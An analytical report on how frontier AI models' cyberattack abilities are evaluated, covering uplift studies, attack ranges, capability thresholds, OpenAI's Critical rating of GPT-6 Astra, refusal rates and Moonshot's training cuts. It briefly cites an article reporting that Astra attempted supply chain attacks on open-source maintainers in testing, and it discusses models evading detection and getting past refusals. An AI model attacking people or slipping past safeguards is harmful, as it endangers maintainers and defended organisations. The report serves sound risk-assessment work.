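In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how people attacked a network with and without a language model. They recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while the other had no language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network, most of which was not directly reachable from outside.

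The researchers checked each reported finding against the evidence, and experts gave it between 1 and 8 points for severity. People with the model produced more valid findings on more machines than people without it, and more of these people reached the internal machines. The same model, working alone on the same network with the same testing budget, never gained a foothold on an internal machine. Testing the model alone would therefore have underestimated its value to a skilled attacker. The size of the underestimate is uncertain because the comparison rests on a single autonomous run of one inexpensive model. The highest individual score went to someone who worked without a model.

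People with the model strayed outside the agreed scope far more often. That matters a great deal to a company that hires testers but not to a criminal, who has no agreed scope.

Evidence about beginners is thinner. In 2024, Meta's volunteers gained no significant advantage from Llama 3 405B over a search engine, but that model is far behind current ones. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one beginner who used the CAI framework, and compared the results with those of people who had attempted a national security challenge. It reports that the tool helped the beginner get started more easily and choose a strategy faster. But one person's results can't show how much a typical beginner would gain, and learning to solve contest puzzles differs from attacking a company.

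Tests of autonomous agents fill part of this gap. If an agent can complete an attack from one instruction, the person giving the instruction needs little skill. But on the ranges, experts set up the agent and gave it access to the network, and a beginner would have to do both.

### Two readings of one result

AISI concluded from Claude Mythos Preview's first three complete runs of The Last Ones that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. AISI could not say whether it could also attack well-defended ones.

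The first conclusion treats the result as the minimum a model can do. A single success without cheating proves that an attack is possible, so UK AISI and CAISI could draw the same conclusion about Kimi K3, although it finished the range in only one of ten runs. A model might do more with a larger budget or a skilled partner. But the conclusion applies only to organisations that resemble the range, such as the small operators Meserole described.

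A company whose security staff monitor its network could reasonably give less weight to a perfect score from a test range that nobody was monitoring. In the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a good defending agent stopped every flag capture in two scenarios. Irregular found GPT-6 Astra hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection.

That objection has weakened since April 2026, because both Astra models solved AISI's much better secured Zero Energy range in every completed run. Good settings and automatic controls may therefore not be enough to stop such models, although that range had no human defenders either.

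### Where does AI make an attack cheaper?

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to connect benchmark scores to defence. They start from the stages of an attack: studying the target, preparing the tools, delivering them, breaking in, installing something that preserves access, controlling it remotely, and stealing or damaging something. For each stage, they ask how much AI would reduce the attacker's cost.

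The method has four steps:

1. Collect a "basket" of typical attacks. The researchers examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks, along with records of past incidents, and chose seven types, including phishing and attacks that use zero-days.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort or expertise. Incident records and experts' estimates supplied this information.
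3. Test how far a model reduces those costs, for example by finishing sooner, succeeding more often or requiring less skill.
4. Combine the results into a score for the change in cost.

The researchers compare this to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a basket of goods. The weighting matters because help with a stage that is already easy changes little. An attacker who can already copy a convincing email gains less from a model that writes one than from a model that finds a zero-day, which can take an expert months.

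For the first trial, in March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 private contest tasks from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11. It succeeded on 40% of tasks about avoiding detection and hiding the attacker's identity, but on only 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets. They also criticised other tests for neglecting evasion and the ability to keep access.

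The trial measured how often the model solved each type of task, and the researchers used those rates to suggest where costs might fall. They didn't measure what it would have cost for a person to do the same work. Irregular estimated that Astra's successes cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but this compares two models and also leaves out the cost of a person doing the work.

The framework is still useful for choosing defences. By September 2026, Astra had succeeded on all of Irregular's short exploitation tasks but only 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks. These figures can't be compared directly with Gemini's because the task sets differ, but exploitation is clearly no longer harder than evasion for the best model. A defender who accepts this evidence would spend more on detecting intruders, because the difficulty of exploiting software flaws may no longer be enough to delay them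 for long.

### Capability thresholds

Developers use test results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their safety policies require stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds of six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that published it and that Meserole directs. The table paraphrases some of these thresholds as they stood in January 2026.

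| Company and level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Take over a company-sized network that follows best practice, from start to finish, without human help |
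| Microsoft, Critical | Help a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or help well-resourced experts carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

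Most of these policies address the concerns that a model will let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and that it will carry out whole attacks by itself. They contain less about highly skilled attackers, who may gain less from a model but could do more damage with it.

A range such as Zero Energy can test something close to Meta's first threshold, but the other thresholds are harder to turn into a score. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled how much help is "significant" or which practices make a system well protected. Two companies could therefore reach different decisions from the same results, and each decides about its own product.

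According to the Forum, a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it remains unclear which combination of evidence would. The Forum suggests checking several bottlenecks, such as finding zero-days, writing complex malicious software and attacking a hardened target without help. For each one, the developer should ask whether the model does significantly better than the other resources an attacker could use. A rise from 60% to 80% on a benchmark doesn't show this unless the testers also know what people can do without the model.

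### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early tests and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that the model met the threshold. In the meantime, it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. It released Astra on 3 September with tighter limits on advanced security work.

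The older tests couldn't have supported this decision. OpenAI had used its private contest tasks and CVE-Bench to assess the High level, but its models had since saturated both. Scores on these tests may show that a model has passed High, but they can't be used to measure how far beyond that level it is.

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench was also weak evidence. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the benchmark supplies the flaws and their patches, so a perfect score doesn't show that an agent could discover a flaw and break into any browser. OpenAI's newer set of V8 flaws was more informative because Astra couldn't have memorised the answers. While working on that set, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its exploits.

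The best evidence came from two trials on real software. Experts supervised the model, Astra, for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. In one trial, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and then adapted its exploit to the official release. In the other, it took under 12 hours to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system, going from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

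These trials show that Astra could do the kind of work OpenAI's first Critical condition describes, but the condition refers to "many" systems and the trials covered two. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. The results may differ partly because OpenAI's experts let Astra run for many hours with internet access and up to 64 assistants, while Irregular kept its tests offline. The two organisations may also define "hardened" differently.

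The rating was a sensible precaution even if Astra hadn't fully met the definition. Rating a model too high delays its release and frustrates legitimate users, but a rating that is too low could let attackers use the model's abilities to do damage the company can't undo.

OpenAI also considered specific disasters: an exploit that spreads on its own through widely used software, an attack on industrial machinery, and a break-in to financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assessed whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time or money an attacker needs. This resembles the DeepMind method, but OpenAI's published summary gives no estimates of those savings.

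### Tests with the safeguards off

A highly capable model can score poorly because it refuses tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it scored 9.4% on Cybench in tests by Kassianik and colleagues. A developer who used that score to decide how strong the model's safeguards should be would be assuming that the safeguards already worked.

For this reason, UK AISI and CAISI turned off the safeguards around the American models when comparing those models with Kimi K3. This may not remove every refusal, because the safeguards were separate systems around the models, and some refusals come from a model's own training. The Forum reports that developers often test a model before adding safeguards, again afterwards to see how much the safeguards reduce harmful abilities, and once more close to release.

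The version of a model that the public gets can behave very differently. OpenAI's system card compares standard access with Daybreak Blue, a form of access that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders.

| Type of request | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% completed | 92% | 5% | 90% |
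| Simulated attacks for security testing | 7.4% | 76.9% | 8% | 66% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models completed every request to find, analyse or patch vulnerabilities. At launch, the standard version of Astra would review code and write patches but refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Gooding. OpenAI notes that the benchmark results in its September announcement reflect Daybreak Blue access, so they don't show what an ordinary subscriber could get the model to do.

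Astra refused 91.5% of a set of security requests designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker can try more than once, so the remaining 8.5% matters. But OpenAI also has filters that can block an answer, and it can restrict or ban an account that keeps asking. The risk from the public version therefore depends on whether an attacker can get past all these safeguards for long enough to finish an attack. Neither the refusal rate nor the ability score measures this by itself.

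### Moonshot's training change

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without filters, so they offer little protection. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to make the model itself less skilled at attacks.

Moonshot noticed that its model got better at exploiting flaws as training progressed. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage, in which the model learns by being rewarded for success. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

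Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with defences switched on. The agent got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open-weight models.

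| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. All four success rates match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7), so the test may have only 21 tasks. If so, the 9.5-point difference between the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro is just two tasks, which could easily be luck.

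If the effect is real, its small size suggests that much of the skill comes from learning to program. Maier says that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in its training. But the released version was trained without those tasks and still solved about four fifths of the test.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending what attackers could do with freely available models, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, which is consistent with Moonshot's claim. The cuts did little to keep the ability away from attackers, though, because they could already download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

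### Evidence from outside the benchmarks

Agents have found flaws in real software, which confirms that their skills carry over from tests. Meserole cites one agent that found and repaired a flaw in the SQLite database during a 2024 DARPA contest, and another, Google's Big Sleep, that had found about 20 zero-days in widely used open-source software by August 2025. In Irregular's 2026 tests, Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date phone that let an app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. These discoveries are better evidence about finding flaws than about completing an attack, because the people running the searches had permission and time, and nobody was trying to stop the agents.

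Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at many stages of their operations, from studying targets to stealing data, and that less skilled criminals had used AI to write ransomware, which they then sold. In some of the cases that Rodriguez and colleagues collected for their 2025 framework, attackers used AI for more routine work, such as looking up known flaws, fixing scripts and making fraudulent emails more persuasive. These records cover only detected misuse, and they rarely show whether an attack would have failed without AI.

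Vulnerability counts give broader but less direct evidence about attacks. The number recorded each year has risen over the long term, but attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, and many flaws may not lead to anything worth stealing. A higher count therefore doesn't by itself show that attacks have increased. Even if an agent can turn a flaw into a working exploit, attackers may not use that exploit.
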